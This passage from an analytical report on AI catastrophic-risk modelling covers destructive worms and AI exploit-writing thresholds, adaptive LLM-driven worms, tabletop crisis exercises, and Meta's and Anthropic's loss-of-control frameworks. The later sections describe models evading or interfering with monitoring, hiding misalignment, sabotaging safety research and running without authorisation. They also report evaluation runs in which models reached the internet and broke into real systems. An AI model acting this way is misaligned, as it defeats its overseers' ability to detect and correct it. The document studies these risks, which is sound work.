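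The attackers' preparations support the same conclusion. Russian hackers started work on NotPetya in December 2016, and a trial version of WannaCry existed by February 2017 but had no means of spreading. Both teams were therefore building the rest of a worm before the leak gave them a way to spread it. However, the Russian hackers may have obtained the NSA's tools by February, two months before everyone else, which makes the leak's effect harder to isolate.

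The attackers may have waited because they could not make such an exploit themselves, which Halstead and Righetti find more likely for North Korea than for Russia. Or they may have had their own exploits and kept them for spying, because releasing a worm reveals the exploit and prompts a patch. Using a leaked exploit did not reveal their own. Under either explanation, exploits of this quality were scarce even for governments.

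The leak is weaker evidence about amateurs, who matter most in the AI scenario. Anyone could download EternalBlue after 14 April, yet states carried out both major attacks. This suggests the rest of the worm was too hard for most lone hackers to finish before potential victims installed the patch. Even North Korea's version contained many errors. One possible exception is EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the NSA's tools and appeared about a month after the leak. Its unknown developer gave it no destructive function and withdrew it when the press noticed.

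Chinese state-linked hackers used similarly powerful exploits against Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021 and its SharePoint document software in 2025. Microsoft judged the Exchange flaws suitable for a worm, but no worm on the scale of WannaCry followed. A worm on that scale therefore requires someone who has a powerful exploit and also wants to cause widespread destruction.

### From the bottleneck to a scenario

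Halstead and Righetti call the scarce ingredient of a destructive worm an "elite exploit". They define this as an exploit that infects a machine without the user doing anything, lets the attacker run programs on it remotely, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. They argue that making one is harder than all the other work on the worm combined.

Prices support this. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes data sells for about $1,000. The paper also reports a preliminary search in which Claude reviewed a Google list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited since 2020. The search found nine elite exploits, five of them from 2025, and traced none to a hobbyist or lone criminal.

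They then restated the bottleneck as a capability that researchers could test. AI crosses their threshold if a study finds that access to frontier models enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. By their definition, a moderately skilled hacker is a professional who could spend several weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation.

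In a study of 40 such hackers, ten would have to succeed. Researchers would then have ten dangerous exploits, and would need to get the flaws fixed before anyone stole the exploits. Active Site avoided a similar problem in its laboratory trial by using a harmless virus, but an exploit for fake software would not show whether AI can defeat real defences. Halstead and Righetti suggest that paying defenders to search for flaws with a new model might reveal more about its abilities than standard tests do.

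In the finished scenario, a lone professional hacker who wants to cause chaos or prove a point downloads a highly capable AI model that has no safeguards. Within three months, the model helps the hacker find an unknown flaw in software that runs on tens of millions of computers and write an elite exploit for it. The model also helps with the rest of the worm, including the part that destroys data. The hacker releases the worm, which spreads across the world before the software's maker can write a patch and users can install it. Companies lose their records and stop trading, and the total damage is at least $10 billion.

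### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk estimate covers five groups of attackers, based on RAND's levels of skill and resources. Each group *i* has a capability *C*, the chance that a randomly chosen member could launch such a worm within a year, and a willingness *W*, the chance that at least one member would do so if able. *D* is the damage from an attack.

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *C*₁*W*₁)(1 − *C*₂*W*₂) … (1 − *C*₅*W*₅)

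expected damage = chance of an attack × *D*

Each bracket is the chance that one group does not attack. The model covers only the first attack in a year, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

The table shows the estimates assuming no further AI progress. Each cell gives three percentages: the paper's estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's. Capability is the product of the two middle columns.

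| Attacker | Can make an elite exploit | Can make the rest of the worm | At least one would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Lone professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal gang | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| State team of 100, as in North Korea | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
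| State team of 1,000, as in Russia | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

With these medians, the formula gives an annual chance of attack of about 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. The historical rate, two attacks in 17 years, is about 12% a year. The three estimates differ almost tenfold, although Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the risk. In the authors' and experts' figures, most of the risk comes from the strongest states, but in the superforecasters' figures, most of it comes from gangs and weaker states.

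The authors' estimates and the survey agree most closely on capability. This is partly because the authors adjusted their estimates for the groups with the least evidence to be roughly in line with the survey.

How much AI raises the chance of an attack depends heavily on whether it helps with the rest of the worm as well as the exploit. Suppose AI raises lone professionals' chance of making an elite exploit to 25%, and the paper's other estimates stay the same. They would then add 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 percentage points, raising the total chance of an attack from 4% to 6%. If AI also makes the rest of the worm easy, they would add 0.25 × 0.85, or 21 percentage points, raising the total to 25%. On the median expert's figures, help with the exploit alone adds nothing, because lone professionals could not build the rest of the worm.

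Halstead and Righetti expect a model that can write elite exploits to be good at the other programming too. That is plausible, but a developer should test both skills.

They estimate that AI at the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage each year. In their simulation, *D* ranges from $1 billion to $150 billion, with a geometric midpoint of about $12 billion. At that value, a rise from 4% to 25% adds about $2.4 billion a year, while a rise from 4% to 6% adds only $0.2 billion. The published range is therefore much more consistent with a model that helps with the whole worm than with one that helps only with the exploit. Elsewhere they argue for a minimum *D* of $10 billion, which would move the midpoint to $39 billion and triple both annual increases.

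The formula may also understate the risk from large groups. If a quarter of lone professionals are able and only one is willing, the chance that the willing one is able is 25%. If ten are willing, the chance that at least one is able is 94%. The authors acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey people on both the model's parameters and the total risk, which SaferAI has yet to do. They invited 33 people, and 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the summer of 2025. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered. The experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the authors'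 own estimates. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, they could not discuss their answers and revise them.

The direct questions, from the first wave, gave these medians:

| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI crosses the threshold | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $10 billion |
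| The same, if AI crosses the threshold | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Respondents assumed that developers had released the models' weights openly and without safeguards. The AI rows therefore show what the capability could do if anyone could use it freely, not what would happen under a company's normal release policy.

Both groups' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack roughly triple, but their dollar figures for damage are much less reliable. Actual damage since 2009 has averaged around $1 billion a year, and the paper treats the survey's $10 billion to $15 billion as implausible. The same respondents' answers about a $10 billion attack imply expected damage of only $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters.

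Part of the gap may come from very small probabilities, because few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that damage would fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If damage in that range is valued at $3 trillion, that chance alone adds $3 billion to the expected total.

### Whether today's amateurs resemble those of 2000

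The high willingness assigned to lone hackers in the model is based on an earlier period. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the cost of cyber catastrophes, lists 13 major worms from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti confidently attribute three of them to hobbyists or lone professionals, and tentatively attribute five more. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, took about two person-weeks to write and infected some 50 million computers. Its creator apparently wanted to demonstrate hacking skill.

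Microsoft then began releasing patches on a regular schedule and made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Email filters also improved. Amateurs largely disappeared from the list, and the paper infers that they lost the ability but not the desire.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only two of the 13 worms damaged data. Most of the others clogged networks or attacked particular websites. They show that people were willing to cause disruption, but they are little evidence that people would destroy strangers' files. The motives behind almost a third of the worms on the full list are unknown.

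A skilled hacker today also has more profitable options than releasing a worm. Apple and Google offer up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and ransomware gangs make more by choosing their victims. A worm attracts police attention, too. The criminals behind Conficker infected about ten million computers in 2008 but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had become too notorious. But if AI crossed the threshold, thousands of people could make exploits and prices would collapse, so selling them would be a less attractive alternative.

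The comparison only has to hold for a small share of hackers. Survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals worldwide, so a quarter of them is 2,500 to 25,000 people. If one in 5,000 would release a destructive worm in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is between 39% and 99%. The worms of 1999 to 2004 cannot establish whether the true rate is one in 5,000 or one in 500,000. At the lower rate, the chance falls to between 0.5% and 5%.

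### What the near misses show

The damage estimate relies on a different use of history, which is to ask how much worse the 2017 attacks could have been. The survey did not cover this, so the figures are the authors' own. They use four methods:

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another six to eight hours | $66 billion to $210 billion |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of its output, the share Ukraine's finance minister reported for that country | $408 billion |
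| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine, at $500 each | $50 billion |
| The insurer Lloyd's imagines a ransomware worm that spreads by email | $85 billion to $193 billion |

Halstead and Righetti report $25 billion for the third method, but 100 million computers at $500 each come to $50 billion. They conclude that the worst case in 2017 was on the order of $100 billion.

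Under the first method, 13 more hours of doubling would have led WannaCry to infect every vulnerable computer in the world and do $3.9 trillion of damage. This is unrealistic because a real outbreak slows as the worm runs out of new machines and companies disconnect their networks. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, since a firm that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The WannaCry row is based on almost $9,000 of damage per computer, while the Lloyd's scenarios imply about $2,600. At the lower figure, eight more hours would have cost about $62 billion instead of $210 billion.

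Near misses can also mislead because analysts can easily remove the lucky events and leave in the unlucky ones. WannaCry's web address was good luck for the victims. Maersk was unlucky that NotPetya reached it through a single computer in Ukraine that ran the accounting program, but it recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one backup server offline. An analyst who removed only the web address and the power cut would exaggerate the damage such attacks typically do.

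The damage was limited partly because the Russian hackers designed NotPetya to stay mainly within Ukraine, and because both worms used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Neither factor had much to do with luck, and neither would limit an attacker who wanted maximum destruction and could exploit a new, unpatched flaw.

Defences have improved since then. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and current security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit today. The near misses make it quite credible that a worm could have caused tens of billions of dollars in damage in 2017, but a figure of $100 billion depends on assumptions about how fast companies would have reacted, which the actual attacks did not test.

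### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Software makers can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. The formula for the added damage does not include any defensive benefit from AI. Halstead and Righetti discuss this benefit separately and conclude that it depends on timing.

AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it can speed up writing exploits and patches. It does much less to speed up installing patches, which depends on millions of users and on companies that first check whether an update will break something. The authors estimate that it takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users of popular software to install a patch. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched Windows flaws, the first 31 minutes after the patch came out. Attackers with such a model could have weeks to exploit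 each flaw.

Defenders may have the advantage in the longer term because they can use AI to check new software before releasing it. Apple and Google issue new operating systems about once a year, so the authors expect these checks to start reducing the risk six to twelve months after a capable model becomes available. The net effect after that is unclear.

AI can also help attackers more than defenders and still reduce the number of worms. If only governments are able to attack, and they don't want to, giving them more exploits changes little, while every flaw that defenders fix makes everyone safer. The danger in the worm scenario comes from AI giving exploits to people who wanted to attack but lacked the skill.

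Respondents compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the model private, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and guards against jailbreaks. In the other, selected defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group thought both would lower the risk, but individual estimates varied widely. Several doubted four months was long enough. Others worried that skilled groups would steal a private model and sell the exploits it produced, in which case refusals would stop only amateurs acting alone.

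### Missed dates and a different kind of worm

The survey also asked when AI would cross the threshold. The summary of Halstead and Righetti's report gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later section gives 2032 and 2030. Respondents made these forecasts before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts "appear conservative".

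None of the exploits Anthropic described for Mythos Preview had all four elite features. The closest gave full control of a machine without any action by its user, but it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system running on far fewer than ten million machines. Expert teams with large computing budgets produced these exploits, so the results do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. Still, the authors find it hard to rule out that an open model of the same ability, without safeguards, would cross their threshold. In August OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

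The assumption of open release did not hold for Mythos. Anthropic first gave it to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, and later released a version called Fable with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. These releases were closer to the survey's two alternatives than to the scenario behind the headline figures.

A newer kind of worm may not need an elite exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a working prototype that devises a separate attack for each machine it targets. It plans each new attack with an openly available language model, which it runs on the computers it has taken over. The paper presents this design as a new threat because it does not depend on any particular flaw, whereas patching one flaw could stop WannaCry. Scientific American reports that the researchers built the prototype in an isolated virtual environment, so it cannot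 infect outside computers.

Halstead and Righetti had deliberately left such worms out. They say elite exploits would make a destructive worm much easier to build, but they don't claim that these exploits are necessary. Their expert reviewers suggested three other routes: combining many weaker exploits, spreading through popular websites, and changing the worm's code after release. A developer that tested only for elite exploits could therefore miss a danger that arises earlier.

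Arguments from precedent are generally weak when a new threat faces different limits from past ones. WannaCry and NotPetya show what held attackers back in 2017, when a worm could follow only instructions written in advance. An adaptive worm would face other limits, such as finding enough computers powerful enough to run a language model, and the 2017 attacks provide no evidence about how hard those limits are to overcome.

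## Tabletop exercises on AI crises

The damage from WannaCry depended partly on how people reacted, which analysts can study from records. For a crisis that has not happened yet, such as an outbreak of adaptive worms, analysts can instead ask the people who would have to deal with it to rehearse their response in a tabletop exercise.

Governments are starting to use tabletop exercises for AI. In July 2026, members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. In October, Japan's finance minister said that the G7 intends to hold exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of such exercises. AGI, or artificial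 general intelligence, usually means AI that could match people at any intellectual task.

### How an exercise runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours acting as the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Participants need no preparation, and they represent the interests of their assigned post without having to imitate anyone who has held it.

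1. Opening situation. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports, and answers questions. Anything the scenario leaves out stays as it is today.
2. First decisions. The group discusses its aims and the options that its imaginary staff have prepared, then recommends a course of action to the president.
3. New events. The facilitator moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the group has to decide again.
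4. Debrief. Participants judge their first decisions with hindsight. Some groups also work out what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the harm.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and list the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players lacked, and the plans they wished someone had already written.

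Organisers can also control who takes part at each stage. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes an exercise that CISA, the US cyber agency, ran in June 2024. In the scenario, which CISA has since published, hackers got around a custom AI agent that defended an organisation's email. CISA kept some government participants out of the first two of three modules, then brought them in to see how companies would work with newcomers after an incident had begun. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts. It aimed to find weaknesses in response plans and in the way organisations share information, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.

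### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants included seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but players have to choose a response and decide how to prevent further attacks. One week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

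The players' preferred response to the first attack depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

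The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in locking down networks. If the president blamed China for an attack that AI agents had launched, the response could start a war and drive away the partner the United States most needed. A threat model that stops at the attacker's last step omits this harm. SaferAI's formula for cyber damage, for example, has no term for a government's response.

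The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups also wanted to shut down machines that the attackers could use, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk, so for infrastructure they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Private companies run many of the systems, some of which come from abroad, so officials would need cooperation from firms they might never have dealt with. Some players pointed out that a compromised machine might not respond to a remote shutdown command and would need a physical switch.

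Players who tried to order a shutdown of vulnerable systems found that the order depended on a list, a set of contacts and a type of switch that they did not have. Survey respondents could have agreed that the government should shut down those systems without thinking about these requirements.

Only one of the four groups noticed that its plans relied on telephone and internet networks that the AI agents had probably compromised. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing a gap like this, there is a 75% chance that a single group will miss it, a 32% chance that four groups will all miss it, and a 6% chance that ten will. RAND's short format makes it practical to repeat the exercise with that many groups.

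The organisers made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. They plan larger changes for later runs. For example, players may be able to trace the attack quickly, start with better-protected infrastructure, or receive ready-made response plans to criticise.

### Officials who could not agree that it was a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

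The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so ministers could not act against the company without admitting their own failure. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer keep such a model away from criminals.

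The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-aided attacks becomes a national emergency, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. International negotiations were too slow to help.

Delays like these would be harmful in an outbreak such as WannaCry. If the number of infected machines doubles every 1.2 hours, as Halstead and Righetti assumed in one of their calculations, it grows by 78% with each hour of debate. But a tabletop exercise cannot show how long the debate would last. Robot Insurgency fits more than a week of events into two hours, so organisers can see where a group gets stuck but not how long real officials would be stuck there.

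*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used the same format for biology. In ten exercises, 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

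This adds to Righetti's model, in which AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. Early warning would do little to stop an attacker from releasing a virus, but it could reduce the deaths that follow.

### Role-play as a controlled comparison

RAND has also used role-play to measure whether a language model helps attackers write better plans, with teams playing the attackers in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

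The main comparison involved 12 teams of three. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. The researchers wrote four scenarios with different kinds of attackers, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company, and randomly assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each also had one of two language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Three more teams, with different mixes of experience, also used a model.

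Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). The researchers combined the two scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score is appropriate because an attack fails if either part is unworkable.

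Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. The models gave some troubling answers, but these generally repeated information that was easy to find online.

With so few teams, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. If scores for similar teams had a standard deviation of one point, a simple comparison of four teams without a model and eight with one would miss a real one-point benefit about 70% of the time. The benefit would have to be about 1.9 points to give the study an 80% chance of detecting it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and they recommend using more teams in future.

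The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from the summer of 2023. Later models have matched expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, though troubleshooting is only part of an attack plan. On planning, Amazon's 2026 comparison did not confirm a material benefit for biological weapons. The null result may have been right about the 2023 models, but it is very weak evidence that today's models are safe.

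RAND's scoring method has lasted better, since Righetti's AI threshold for planning uses the same nine-point scale.

### Games, scripts and small samples

Players in a tabletop exercise know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so they may act differently from officials in a real crisis. When the rogue AI agents appeared in Robot Insurgency, players discussed counterattacks ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. The exercise cannot show whether officials who had to live with the resulting blackout would be more cautious, or more aggressive out of fear. In addition, two-thirds of the players were analysts, and only the last of the four groups consisted entirely of current and former government officials and staff.

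The events that facilitators choose shape the findings. RAND lists the need to identify the attacker quickly as a main lesson of Robot Insurgency, but the scenario's designers had deliberately withheld the attacker's identity. Likewise, the European officials worried about confronting a national AI champion because there was one in the script. The discovery about compromised telephone networks is more informative because a player had to work it out.

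Companies' private exercises have the same problem. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are rehearsing the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off services such as banking, power or water. Their planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI. Rehearsing that reaction can prepare a company for it but provides no evidence that it would occur. Many industry insiders told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months, a forecast that rehearsals also cannot test.

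Most scenarios also have few runs. Rich Girven, one of RAND's organisers, counts 52 runs in a year across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. Even a unanimous result from four groups is weak evidence of how common a response would be. If only 47% of all possible groups would make a given choice, there is a 5% chance that all four would make it. The small changes between runs of Robot Insurgency also make it harder to tell why groups behaved differently.

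The organisers reply that they are looking for gaps, not estimating probabilities. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem or how they relate. Mouton and colleagues write that they want to explore many possible futures, not predict which will happen. OpenAI told Axios that the scenarios in its own exercises are "not treated as inevitable".

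Some earlier organisers were more ambitious. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which draws on 30 sessions of a game about AI's future, describes role-play as a way to "predict a possible future" if people follow certain strategies. It also lists more modest aims, such as finding critical decision points and gaps in research.

The reply is convincing when the goal is to find gaps. If one group worries about compromised telephones, that is reason enough to check the backup system, no matter how many other groups would have missed the problem. Someone still has to check, because the players may not know about a plan that already exists. Ignorance of a plan would also be dangerous in a real crisis, but the remedy would be to train officials rather than write a second plan.

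Tabletop exercises are less convincing when organisers use them to rank the gaps that players identify. A government that cannot afford everything on the players' list needs to know how much each item would reduce the harm, and a discussion without a comparison group cannot show that. RAND's planned reruns of Robot Insurgency could help if they compared groups that can trace the attack with groups that cannot.

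Such a comparison would need many more runs. Suppose that half of all groups blame the wrong attacker without the new capability and a quarter do so with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an improvement, RAND would need about 58 runs of each version, or 116 in total. At ten players per run, it would need 1,160 people, and very few of them could be officials who have handled a national crisis.

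## Loss of control, a threat without precedent

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario never learned why the AI agents had attacked. They could still discuss how to respond, because they would need to protect the water supply whatever the attacker's motives. But an analyst has to specify a cause to estimate how likely such a crisis is or to work out which test would give warning of it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Analysts of other threats had evidence from real cases. Halstead and Righetti had two worms, and SaferAI had ransom payments and court cases. Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system with catastrophic results. There may also be no human attacker whose budget or criminal record analysts could study. The system might pursue a goal its developer never intended, or do damage while carrying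 out the job it was given. Specialists who agree that loss of control could end in disaster often disagree about how, so they could not agree on the top event of a fault tree.

### Meta counts the failure of control as the outcome

When Meta added loss of control to its framework in version 2, it did not try to list the harms, as it does for cyberattacks and weapons, because many "may not be reasonably foreseeable". It lists failures of the technical and organisational measures that keep people in charge, and it currently has two:

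| Outcome | How it might come about | Example of an early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment | New abilities appear faster than testers can assess them, or behaviour in tests stops predicting behaviour in use | The model consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more |
| Developers can no longer monitor a model in operation | The model interferes with monitoring or avoids it | The model can pursue a second, conflicting task without doing its main task noticeably worse |

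A model that shows an early sign moves on to harder and more realistic tests, as in Meta's cyber assessments.

Meta takes this approach because many paths to disaster involve the same few failures. An AI system is more likely to succeed in stealing money, falsifying research or disrupting a power grid if testers miss its tendency to do so and monitors then miss the act. A developer that keeps its tests and monitors working gets some protection against all three, and against paths that nobody has listed.

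By the same reasoning, the total risk depends heavily on those few measures. If there are 20 such paths, each with a 1% chance that a model attempts it in a given year, and monitors stop 95% of attempts, then an average of 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 attempts succeed each year. If the monitors stop working, the average rises to 0.2, because the risk on every path becomes 20 times larger at once.

Control could be lost without either of the two failures in the table, for example if people see exactly what a system is doing but cannot stop it. Meta describes a loss of containment, in which a model gets outside the boundaries an organisation has set for it, but treats this as an "emerging" scenario because methods for testing it are immature. Meta's own definition of control includes the ability to contain a system, so the list omits something Meta considers essential.

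Meta's criteria require an outcome to be devastating, but when a developer cannot monitor its model, that alone does not hurt anyone. The approach also depends, then, on an assumption that Meta makes in a footnote, that "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" if an AI system ceased to perform as intended. Meta adds that it would be unrealistic to expect a system that its developer cannot monitor to always perform as intended.

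Meta's assumption is reasonable for a permanent loss of control over a powerful system, because even a 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to 63% over a century. It is much less convincing for the two outcomes on the list, because a developer whose monitoring fails may still be able to switch the model off and repair the monitors. The assumption justifies treating such failures as serious, but it doesn't indicate how soon harm would follow or how large it would be.

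When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal supplies the intent and the model needs only the ability. Loss of control involves no human attacker, so testers also have to measure the model's own tendencies, which Meta calls propensities. The company's examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. Meta calls these figures illustrative and does not explain how it chose them.

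The two-hour sign is already of little use for telling the best models apart, since they can now finish tasks that take a person about a week. Meta considers loss of control about as likely when a model is used only inside the company as when it is released, so tests just before release may come too late.

### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, focuses mainly on the use of AI inside a company. It covers models that existed by 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall.

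Its first threat model is "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

- doing poor work on AI safety research, or actively undermining it
- helping future misaligned models, through computer code or through their training data
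- running without authorisation, outside the company or within it
- interfering with research at other AI developers, or with decisions in major governments

These pathways, like Meta's outcomes, stop well short of a final disaster. But Anthropic, unlike Meta, describes what the model would be doing, which lets it argue that each pathway is unlikely.

Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles, and if it could affect what the model does. Nobody needs to be able to observe it. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is then a product:

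risk = chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic distinguishes between misalignment it already has reason to expect and unknown kinds. It divides the unknown kinds into "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Share that safeguards miss |
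|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (claim 5) |

The other three claims support the whole table. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

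Claim 1 matters most because much of the other evidence is that nothing terrible has been seen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that monitoring would reveal this 90% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model can hide its misalignment so well that monitoring would reveal it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

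For claim 3, Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The misbehaviour in those experiments was easy to notice. For claim 5, Anthropic argues partly that a model would usually have to act many times to cause a catastrophe, which gives monitors many chances to catch it. If a monitor detects one harmful act in ten, a plan that needs 30 acts has only a 4% chance of escaping detection. But that figure assumes that the chance of detecting each act is independent of the others. If the monitor can't detect that type of act at all, repeating it doesn't make detection more likely.

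Anthropic concluded that these claims would make the risk from its eight pathways "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating, in February, was "very low".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the "low" rating for present models but not all of the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz argues that the formula is true by definition, but that this does not make its terms measurable. Context-dependent misalignment may be no less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since it could appear in a context where a model has a lot to gain. Mowshowitz rejects claim 7 outright. A developer that has prepared for eight listed dangers still knows little about its readiness for one that isn't on the list.

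Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real systems three times, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Anthropic also narrowed the kinds of harm it considers. In February, it included harm from models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. This simplifies the argument, because a model that intends harm can be analysed much like a human attacker, in terms of its goals and capabilities. However, it leaves out harm that occurs without an adversary, which is part of what makes loss of control different from an attack.

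### METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument

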